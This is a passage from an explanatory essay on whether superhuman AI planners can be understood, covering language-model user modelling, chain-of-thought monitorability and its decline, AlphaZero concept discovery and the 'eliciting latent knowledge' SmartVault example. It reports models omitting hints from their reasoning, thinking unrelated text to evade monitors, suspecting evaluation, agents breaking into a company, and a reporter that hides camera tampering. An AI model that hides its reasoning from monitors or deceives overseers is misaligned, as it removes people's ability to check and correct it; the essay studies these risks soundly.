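*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this kind of probing to models that process images and video, and found that many attention heads tracked the main character's belief. However, Noor is a character in a story, whereas an Oracle has to deal with the false beliefs of the person it is talking to.

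*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a small study on a personal website, used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad, to test whether a model represents what its user believes. Another language model played a user who believed the claim, disbelieved it, or wasn't sure. The simulated user hinted at this view, changed the subject for several turns, then returned with a neutral question. At that point, a probe on the model Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time for claims left out of the probe's training. A classifier that used only the words scored 57.9%. A probe for whether the claim was actually true scored 78.3%, so the model represented the user's opinion as well as the facts.

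The study also tested where the information came from by blocking the model from looking back at the user's first message. The accuracy of the probe for the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, not much better than guessing among three options, while the probe for the truth stayed above 80%. So the model seems to look up what the user thinks when it becomes relevant, and may not keep a running record. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which a model retrieves which character believes what when a question requires it.

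But attempts to change the model's estimate of the user's belief didn't reliably change its answers. The direction that separated believers from disbelievers was different for nearly every claim, which may be why a single edit failed. The author also suspected a bug in one of the tests and thought a larger model might behave differently. So far, there is good evidence that models use estimates of user traits such as income, but much weaker evidence that they use estimates of the user's beliefs about particular facts, which matter more to an explainer.

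### When success on tests is brittle

Good scores on false-belief tasks might reflect memorization. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s, and a model that has read enough of them could learn to name the jug's old contents whenever someone is absent during a swap. It would give the same answer, now wrong, if the story added that the new carton was standing in front of Noor with its label showing.

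Models tend to fail when researchers change the tests. In results that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 got both versions of 97% of the stories right. But when it had to work backwards from what a person did to what they believed, it was right about false beliefs only 53% of the time. Models have improved since then. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best ones match people on many of these tests but still make mistakes when the format changes in simple ways.

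The survey separates literal theory of mind, which is predicting in words what someone thinks, from functional theory of mind, which is behaving accordingly. Models can have the first without the second, and the second is the one that matters for an Oracle. A chatbot might correctly answer that the director doesn't know what "queueing theory" means and then base its whole explanation on queueing theory.

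Another test is whether a model can predict how a user will react to an answer. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, gave models a question and an answer, then had them write the user's next message. A model that represents the user's reaction should write a message that follows from the answer, such as a request to clarify the second step. With more random sampling, up to 22% of the messages were follow-ups of this kind. This suggests that models have some ability to predict reactions but don't show it readily. The result may also understate that ability, because developers train chatbots to write answers rather than users' messages.

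### Explaining to novices and experts

The most practical test is whether a model's explanations suit different readers. Developers can build systems that try to do this. *ExPerT* (2026) describes one that estimates a user's expertise from the wording of each question and from how the user types. The paper reports that the system makes material less abstract for novices by reorganising it, gives intermediate users reasoning they can transfer to new cases, and sets explanations for experts within formal theory. Engineers added this listener model on purpose, so it is weak evidence about whether ordinary chatbots have one.

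Models seem to know more about teaching than they use. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models scored higher with a three-step framework based on interviews with expert tutors than with no guidance. They improved by about as much with guidance that a language model had written without seeing any tutoring conversations. The model apparently had useful knowledge about teaching that it applied only after someone had it write that knowledge down, which counts against the idea that models always use everything they know about learners automatically.

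People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations on people learning a strategy. Those given the more highly rated explanations, written by a language model, did no better than those who learned on their own. An expert's short explanations, which focused on the main decision rule, helped learners who had started out stronger. The comparisons between subgroups were exploratory, but they show how a model trained on ratings could learn to predict what readers like without learning to predict well what they will understand.

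A better test would swap the explanations. Have the model explain one plan to a novice and to an expert, give both versions to readers of each kind, and ask them to predict something that neither version mentions. If $s_{ij}$ is the average score of readers of type $i$ with the explanation for type $j$, then the benefit of fitting the reader is

$$F = (s_{nn} + s_{ee}) - (s_{ne} + s_{en})$$

where $n$ stands for novice and $e$ for expert. If the simpler version helps everyone equally, $F$ is zero, and the model has only shown that it can write simply. Suppose instead that novices score 70 with their own version and 40 with the expert one, while experts score 90 with theirs and 85 with the novice one. Then $F$ is 35, and the model has given each reader something the other needed less.

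### Habit or search?

Models sometimes reason explicitly about their reader in their chain of thought. A model that writes "the user is a beginner, so she won't follow the proof; I'll use an example" has predicted the effect of one explanation and chosen another. This is evidence for explicit search, even if only over two options. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) includes reasoning in which a model chooses phrases based on how it expects the user to react. The explicit search hypothesis is therefore true at least some of the time.

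In the main experiments of *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the identity of one of 280 people, some famous and some not, through details such as an email address. Recognising the user changed how Claude Sonnet 5 behaved on tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Across the main experiments on two Claude models, another model checked the reasoning and found explicit mention of a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The drop in confidence roughly persisted with reasoning turned off.

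When the researchers instead told the model that the user worked in AI alignment, it mentioned the user much more often. Turning reasoning off also weakened the effects much more than it had for recognised names. So models may respond to a familiar name mostly automatically and to a statement of expertise partly by reasoning about it. This comparison, in the last row of the earlier table, suggests that the same model can do both. But the tasks measured things like confidence and grading, and an experiment on how well explanations fit their reader could turn out differently.

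If a model's chain of thought doesn't mention its reader, that is weak evidence that the model is ignoring them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that models can adopt a cue about a user's preferences without recording it in their reasoning, and cautions that this doesn't show deliberate concealment. Newer models may also mention the user less often. Zhong and colleagues found that GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 64% and 30% of their reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The latest GPT and Claude models still changed their behaviour.

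Yudkowsky's premise is also about what an explainer needs, and a model could carry an estimate of its reader even if its explanations would be just as good without it. Researchers could test whether the estimate matters by erasing it, leaving the rest of the model alone, and measuring whether people understand the explanations less well. This would be difficult, because the edits Holmov and colleagues made were imprecise, and erasing what a model represents about its reader could easily damage what it represents about nurses and patients, which it needs to make the plan.

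## Can an AI do its thinking in words that people can read?

Yudkowsky's first exception was a planner whose thoughts people can read directly. In 2012 nobody knew how to build a capable one. But the strongest language models now write their long chains of thought mostly in ordinary language, and this didn't start as a way to help people follow their reasoning.

### Attempts to build readable thinking

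An early idea from Christiano for making an AI's thinking readable was to supervise its intermediate steps as well as its final plan. Planning involves many small decisions, including what to think about next. An overseer can rate a sample of these decisions, and training can reinforce the kinds she approves of. For example, if an AI planning a hospital's schedule proposes to start with the laboratory's bookings, she judges whether that is a sensible next step before there is a schedule to judge. The hope is that the system's planning comes to resemble planning that people understand.

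If a system is trained only to produce the same plans as a human expert, and not to work through the same steps, people might not be able to follow how it makes those plans. To predict what an expert would come up with after two weeks of work, the system has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and it could arrive at the right prediction by steps no expert would take.

In the Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI (2021) tried to get readable reasoning steps from human writers. The writers would produce whole text adventure games, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. They would also write down the dungeon master's thoughts, averaging about 250 words per step. One part of a language model would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and another would learn to write the next piece of story from the story so far and that thought.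 The thoughts were supposed to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could use them to predict what would happen next, and that editing a thought would change the story in a controllable way.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games of about 1,000 steps, and another $1 million for a hundred more. It guessed that a hundred games would take 20 author-years. It had one successful partial game by January 2022 and had shut the project down by the end of May 2024. Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how far modern systems could think this way.

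The thoughts in these games did include a model of the listener, because authors had to note things like what the player was probably wondering. But the thoughts were shown to the programmers, not the players, and nothing in the design required the system to predict what a programmer would understand. The authors had already made the thoughts readable by writing in English about things people have words for.

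### Why reasoning models think in text

A few months after MIRI gave up, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Such models learn their phrasing from human writing, so a model trained on many worked solutions will tend to write "so x must be even" where a person would. Reinforcement learning then makes the chains of thought that end in correct answers more likely, but it starts from text that already looks like human working.

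The models also have to write because of how they are built. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, for the current token and for earlier ones, but nothing flows back down. If we count each layer as one step, a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one can't be longer than the stack. To continue, the network has to write a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack along with the rest of the text. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the limit is roughly

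$$\text{steps in sequence} \le L \times (T + 1)$$

A network with 100 layers can do 100 steps in a row without writing anything, and about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens. But a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. So a calculation that needs more than 100 steps in a row has to pass its intermediate results through these tokens.

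In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025) called it lucky that models reason in readable words, since they could have ended up reasoning in opaque lists of numbers. Korbak also pointed out that models had difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to.

Neither cause requires the model to consider a reader. A student who does long division on scrap paper uses ordinary numerals because she learned with them, and she writes down the steps because she can't keep them all in her head. Her teacher can follow the working even if the student never thought about the teacher. In this respect, reasoning models are the closest anyone has come to Yudkowsky's first exception. However, the limit on depth only explains why something has to pass through the tokens, not why it should be English.

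### How much of the thinking gets written down

In July 2025, about forty researchers from rival companies, universities and government institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning was worth protecting. They proposed checking models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, and warned that changes in training or architecture could take this opportunity away.

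Whether this works depends on two properties that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Text can be fully legible and still have very poor coverage. For example, a hospital planner could choose its schedule because of a pattern in the admissions data, then write a clear page about staff preferences that never mentions the pattern.

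Anthropic tested something close to coverage in April 2025. Its researchers added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often made up a justification and didn't mention the hint.

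METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, replied in August 2025 that such text can still be highly informative. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without any working, so it doesn't need to write about it. If the hint is complicated enough, the model has to work it out in its chain of thought, where people can see it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a different objection in 2026. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful by other measures.

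A planning Oracle's chain of thought would probably contain most of the long calculation behind a hospital schedule, because the Oracle couldn't do the calculation without writing it out. But the chain of thought could easily omit a small influence that decided between two similarly good schedules, such as a tendency to favour whichever option the user mentioned first. A hospital director reading it would therefore learn more about how the schedule works than about why the Oracle preferred it.

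OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In these, a second model acts as a monitor and tries to detect some property of the first model's behaviour, for example whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scores the result by multiplying two rates:

$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

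But more text doesn't always help. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor got worse. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable. A director who read an Oracle's thoughts could be misled in the same way, especially if she knew less about scheduling than the Oracle did.

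A chain of thought can also pass these tests without being clear enough for an Oracle's users. A monitor can succeed by noticing one suspicious sentence, but a person who has to decide on a plan needs to follow the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand chains of thought that people can't. That might help catch misbehaviour, but an Oracle's users still couldn't follow its reasoning.

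### Shorter notes and silent steps

If training rewards only results, it does nothing to keep the planner's reasoning in ordinary English. The planner might begin by writing "the laboratory is idle on Tuesday mornings, so move the blood tests there". If "lab Tue idle, move bloods" leads to equally good schedules, it earns the same reward, and any pressure to save tokens favours it. After enough training, the planner might use a made-up word for the whole step. People could still work out the word's meaning from where it occurs, at least as long as it stood for something they had a concept of.

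*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats this kind of drift separately from reasoning that is alien to people. A glossary could fix the drift but not the alien reasoning. If a planner's private word stood for a pattern in hospital life that nobody had noticed, its glossary entry would have to explain something new to the reader.

A change of architecture can also reduce how much a model has to write. A network can send its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, a technique called recurrent depth. With $r$ passes, the earlier limit becomes $r \times L \times (T+1)$. If $r$ is 1,000, a network with 100 layers could do 100,000 steps before writing anything. Without recurrence, it would have to write about 1,000 tokens to do as many. In the extreme case, a model would do all its reasoning in activations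 and write only the answer.

According to reports in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra uses some recurrent depth. Many researchers were alarmed, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of the computation in Astra and OpenAI's other leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so these models are still far from being able to reason silently without limit. However, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* notes that letting a model compute for longer before each token seems to make it more capable, which gives other developers a reason to go further.

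OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the detail is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes results from AISI. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative chains of thought. When it does write at length, monitors can mostly read it as well as they could read Sol, though not in every test. Two abilities have also grown a lot:

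| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Longest maths problems it solves half the time without writing any reasoning, by how long they take a person (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions in AISI's own test | 48% | 93% |

AISI cautioned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But even a third of that would be nearly three times Sol's figure.

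The instructions in the second and third rows included using only lowercase letters and avoiding certain words. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that its models were bad at following such instructions in their chains of thought, in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This was good because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't use it to mislead anyone. Six months later, Astra could solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and small letters throughout its working. When it was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The written thoughts contributed nothing to that answer, though a question that only tests memory may not need any reasoning.

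In adversarial tests, models can sometimes evade this kind of monitoring.

Later work suggests that Astra was not an isolated case. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models with better pretraining, and some with altered architectures, can do more without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, and Inc. Russia reports that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from AISI's own testing that several properties that make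 systems monitorable are weakening.

So far, readers have lost more because models write down less of their thinking than because the writing has become harder to understand. A model that can do half an hour's mathematics without writing out the steps has less need to write. AISI found that people could generally still understand Astra's raw reasoning, despite its compressed style and more phrases with unclear meanings.

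### When the thoughts acquire a reader

The obvious remedy is to reward models for thinking readably. Suppose $c$ is the chain of thought and $a^*$ is the plan it leads to. Training on results alone looks for behaviour that maximises the quality of the plan, $R(a^*)$. If the developers add a reward for thoughts that a reader can follow or approves of, training maximises

$$R(a^*) + \lambda\,A(c)$$

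where $A(c)$ is the reader's rating of the thoughts and $\lambda$ is how much it counts. When $\lambda$ is zero, the thoughts matter only because they help to produce a good plan. When it is above zero, training also selects them by their effect on a reader. Even if the finished planner has only a habit of writing agreeable thoughts, those thoughts have become partly a message.

Here are three planners that training might produce, with ratings out of 100:

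| Planner | Plan quality | Rating of thoughts | Total, $\lambda = 0$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in simple steps and writes them down | 70 | 90 | 70 | 88 | 115 |
| Plans in obscure steps and writes them down | 90 | 30 | 90 | 96 | 105 |
| Plans in obscure steps and writes a clear account of something else | 90 | 90 | 90 | 108 | 135 |

The developers want the first planner. If the first two were the only possible planners, they could get it by setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 and accepting worse plans. Christiano's supervision of intermediate steps was supposed to achieve this. But the third planner beats the first at every setting, and any reward for readability makes it beat the second. This requires no intention to deceive, because training will favour any process that produces good plans and well-rated text.

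The answer therefore depends on whether the third planner is possible. If the real planning is too long to do without writing, the obscure steps have to appear somewhere in the text, where a careful reader might notice them. If the network can plan silently, the text can be about something else. As models become able to do more without writing, people can read less of their thinking, and rewarding readability becomes a less reliable way to make that thinking readable again.

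OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by keeping $\lambda$ at zero. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad ideas in its reasoning if training rewards the outcomes and leaves the reasoning itself unsupervised. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview mainly for this reason, because it would have come under pressure to make the reasoning presentable if customers had read it.

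Pachocki says this method is getting harder to rely on, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at doing without it. He also points out that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions to prevent behavior such as being rude to customers or deleting their files, and this blurs the boundary between private reasoning and supervised speech. The same network produces both, so habits it learns for speech could easily spread to its reasoning.

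Developers can also apply pressure without meaning to. If they read the chains of thought of several candidate models and keep the model with the most reassuring reasoning, they are selecting thoughts for their effect on a reader, even if $\lambda$ is zero. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that much of what models now learn from includes public discussion of how companies read chains of thought. A model trained on that material at least has the information it needs to represent its overseers as an audience.

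There are signs that models sometimes think about who is checking their work. Exame reports that in a November 2026 OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real coding sessions, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. The OpenAI system card has a section on reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. A model that reasons this way is unlike the student who never thought about her teacher, though it isn't necessarily writing its thoughts for whoever is checking.

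This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's first exception, because an AI's thoughts can be readable without being addressed to anyone, but it does limit how developers can get readable thoughts. An AI whose thoughts are readable because it learned human language, or because it imitates thoughts that people wrote down, needs no model of the reader at run time. But if developers restore readability by rewarding it, somebody's reaction has shaped the thoughts.

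### Is it worth keeping?

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) don't expect readable reasoning to solve the problem. They agree that reasoning traces are much more readable than the rest of a model, but they consider the traces misleading and think an AI would have plenty of other places to hide its thoughts. They also think today's AIs have fairly basic and shallow thoughts, and that people will understand less as AIs get smarter. Using other AIs as monitors doesn't reassure them, since a monitor smart enough to understand a superhuman planner may be dangerous itself.

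Even a working alarm wouldn't be enough for them, because someone has to know what to do when it goes off. If developers train the AI until the alarm stops, they may only teach it to hide the relevant thoughts, like the third planner in the table.

Events since 2025 support part of their forecast. Reasoning traces have become less complete, and monitors that read them have missed violations. There is less evidence that models' thoughts are becoming increasingly incomprehensible, since people can still follow most of what Astra writes. Pachocki says that models that do much of their reasoning in text are starting to push the boundaries of science. So thinking in human language apparently doesn't limit a system to what people have already worked out, though new scientific results are often built from familiar concepts.

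Most people who want to preserve readability accept that it is imperfect, but argue that it has already been useful and that nothing else is ready to replace it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, outside investigators had to work out what hundreds of agents had been doing and why. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that they relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and that reasoning in activations would have greatly undermined their work. This is good evidence that chains of thought can reveal a lot about behaviour nobody had expected, even if they don't reveal everything.

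There may also be ways to slow the decline. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, and some of its researchers want the leading companies to agree not to build models that reason mainly without text. Another option is to use a relatively small model that writes out a long chain of thought. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI finding that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach its answer. A hospital that asks for one new schedule a year could afford the extra computing, but a company that answers millions of questions a day has a strong reason to avoid it, and competitors who do avoid it will have cheaper and faster products.

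Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that none of this helps with a planner far beyond human ability, which is the case they care about. That may be true, but a planning Oracle could be useful without being that capable. If it were only somewhat better than the best hospital managers and still needed to write down its long calculations, people could read its thoughts and have a real chance to check a plan before adopting it.

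People would still have to read the text. Each of MIRI's thousand-step games was to contain about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. If an Oracle wrote that much while planning a schedule, the director would need about 20 hours to read it at 250 words a minute. Most of it would concern schedules the Oracle had rejected, so she would want a summary. Companies already often show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text, and whatever writes the summary has to decide which small part of the 300,000 words she needs.

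## Can the thoughts of a superhuman planner be translated afterwards?

If a planner thinks only in activations, there is no text to summarise, so something has to turn the activations into words. Yudkowsky's second exception was a translator that could do this without reasoning about what people understand. Chess is a good place to look for such a translator, because superhuman chess planners already exist and strong players can test whether a supposed explanation helps them play.

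DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network repeatedly to explore how the game might continue. If AlphaZero has any of the ideas that human chess players use, it must have found them independently.

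### Human ideas in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for these ideas. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had turned human ideas such as king safety into formulas, and wrote 116 more themselves. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of the network, using versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training.

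The probes could read many of the concepts from the trained network, but did much worse with the raw board or an untrained network. AlphaZero must therefore have computed something close to these concepts during its training. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast $v$ from nothing but the difference in pieces between the two sides:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + c)$$

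Here $d_P$ is one side's lead in pawns, and the other terms are its leads in knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function $\tanh$ keeps the forecast between a certain loss ($-1$) and a certain win ($+1$). After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights had come close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

The match with human ideas was far from complete. Stockfish's formula for threats at first became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. When the researchers broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

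The probe for Stockfish's overall score was usually accurate, but in a few positions it was badly wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where it was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will deal with it later. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate it. A translator that treated the two assessments as equivalent would usually be right, but it would be wrong in positions like these.

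### Teaching grandmasters something new

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

They represented a concept as a list of weights $v$, one for each activation in a layer. If $z$ stands for the activations in some position, then $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. To find candidates without human labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that would score the preferred line higher at every step:

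$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t$$

The activations are $z_t^{+}$ along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ along a rejected line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the concept. The all-zero vector is excluded because it satisfies the condition trivially. The researchers concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the ideas that decide those positions are probably ones AlphaZero learned late.

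This produced many candidates, and some were useless or already familiar to people. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues collected positions that illustrated each concept and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to be competent at chess but agree with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the student improved more than it would have by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

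The researchers then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each $v$ from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in grandmasters' games:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \text{error}_{\text{human games}}(v) - \text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero games}}(v)$$

The researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates after both filters.

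Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
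|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which makes up for the seemingly wasted move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

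It is impressive that a superhuman planner can teach world champions anything. But Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning the specific ideas taught.

The grandmasters also gained only a small part of AlphaZero's strength. After the lessons they still missed more than half of the puzzles, and each had studied only three or four concepts. The study didn't measure whether they won more games. Schut and colleagues set aside the part of AlphaZero's advantage that comes from computing power, which no lesson can pass on to a person.

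### Was the student a listener model?

AlphaZero only ever played chess, so it did not model the grandmasters. The puzzles were also close to a fixed display, because every grandmaster saw positions followed by AlphaZero's continuations. The researchers chose this format partly to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong.

But the researchers had to choose which of AlphaZero's many ideas to show, and they did this with filters that used stand-ins for people. The student network stood in for a learner, and the researchers kept the concepts that changed its play. The collection of grandmaster games stood in for what people already know. Together, the two stand-ins partly filled the role of a listener model at design time, and the researchers compared the results.

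The student was a poor model of a grandmaster, though, because it had the same architecture as its teacher and learned by adjusting its weights over dozens of passes through the examples. A concept that the student learned easily could be too hard for a person, which may be why 5 of the 13 concepts brought no improvement. The filter could also have removed concepts that a person would have understood immediately. The 97.6% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge cannot be taught, since many candidates were probably familiar already or applied to only one position.

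In 2022, Christiano asked Soares whether AlphaZero's inability to explain itself would be fundamentally hard to fix. Schut and colleagues have made a little progress on this from outside AlphaZero, but their method doesn't produce explanations in words. They wrote the account of the bishop and the queen themselves after studying AlphaZero's calculations, and warned that it may not capture the concept's full depth.

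One could instead give AlphaZero a language output and train it to answer questions about its moves. Human annotators would supply the answers for positions they understand, in the hope that AlphaZero's answers would also be true in positions they don't. Christiano himself had helped show how this could go wrong.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that no person could operate them all. The AI considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each sequence, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

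Some of those sequences put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, so the video looks perfect. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. The problem is getting the AI to report that tampering.

An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $x$ everything a person is shown (the video and the list of actions), and $q$ the question:

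$$\text{direct translator: } T(z, q) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } H(x, q)$$

The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person uses only the categories "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The translator searches the points for the diamond, then reports which category the diamond's location belongs to. The human simulator answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

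Their answers to the question about the diamond might look like this:

| What happens | Truth | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless fake video | No | Yes | No | Yes |

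Developers can train on the first three rows, but both reporters get full marks there, so even perfect labels don't favour either one. Nobody can reliably label the last row, which is the one that matters. If the developers carelessly included it with the person's answer as the label, the human simulator would score four out of four and the direct translator three, which would push training towards the wrong reporter.

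This doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already models the situation. But they wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method with even one believable way to fail. They also considered richer training data and ways of favouring honest reporters, and described a possible failure for each.

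The explaining machine Yudkowsky described in 2012 had to model its user to give the user a true picture of the world. The human simulator also models the user, but it repeats what the user would have believed anyway, without comparing that belief with the world. So the user model that Yudkowsky thought an Oracle would need to be understood also gives a reporter a way to pass every test without revealing the information it has. The direct translator would be a case of his second exception, but nobody can tell from a reporter's test results whether it is a direct translator.

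Eliciting latent knowledge is also a smaller task than explaining a plan. The person chooses the question, so the reporter doesn't have to pick twenty facts out of a million. If the reporter answers no to "Is the camera showing what is really there?", the person can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

A reporter for AlphaZero would have the same problem. An annotator who saw the bishop move would probably write that White is developing a piece, and a human simulator would learn to write that too, while a direct translator would mention the pawn.

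### Learning concepts without human answers

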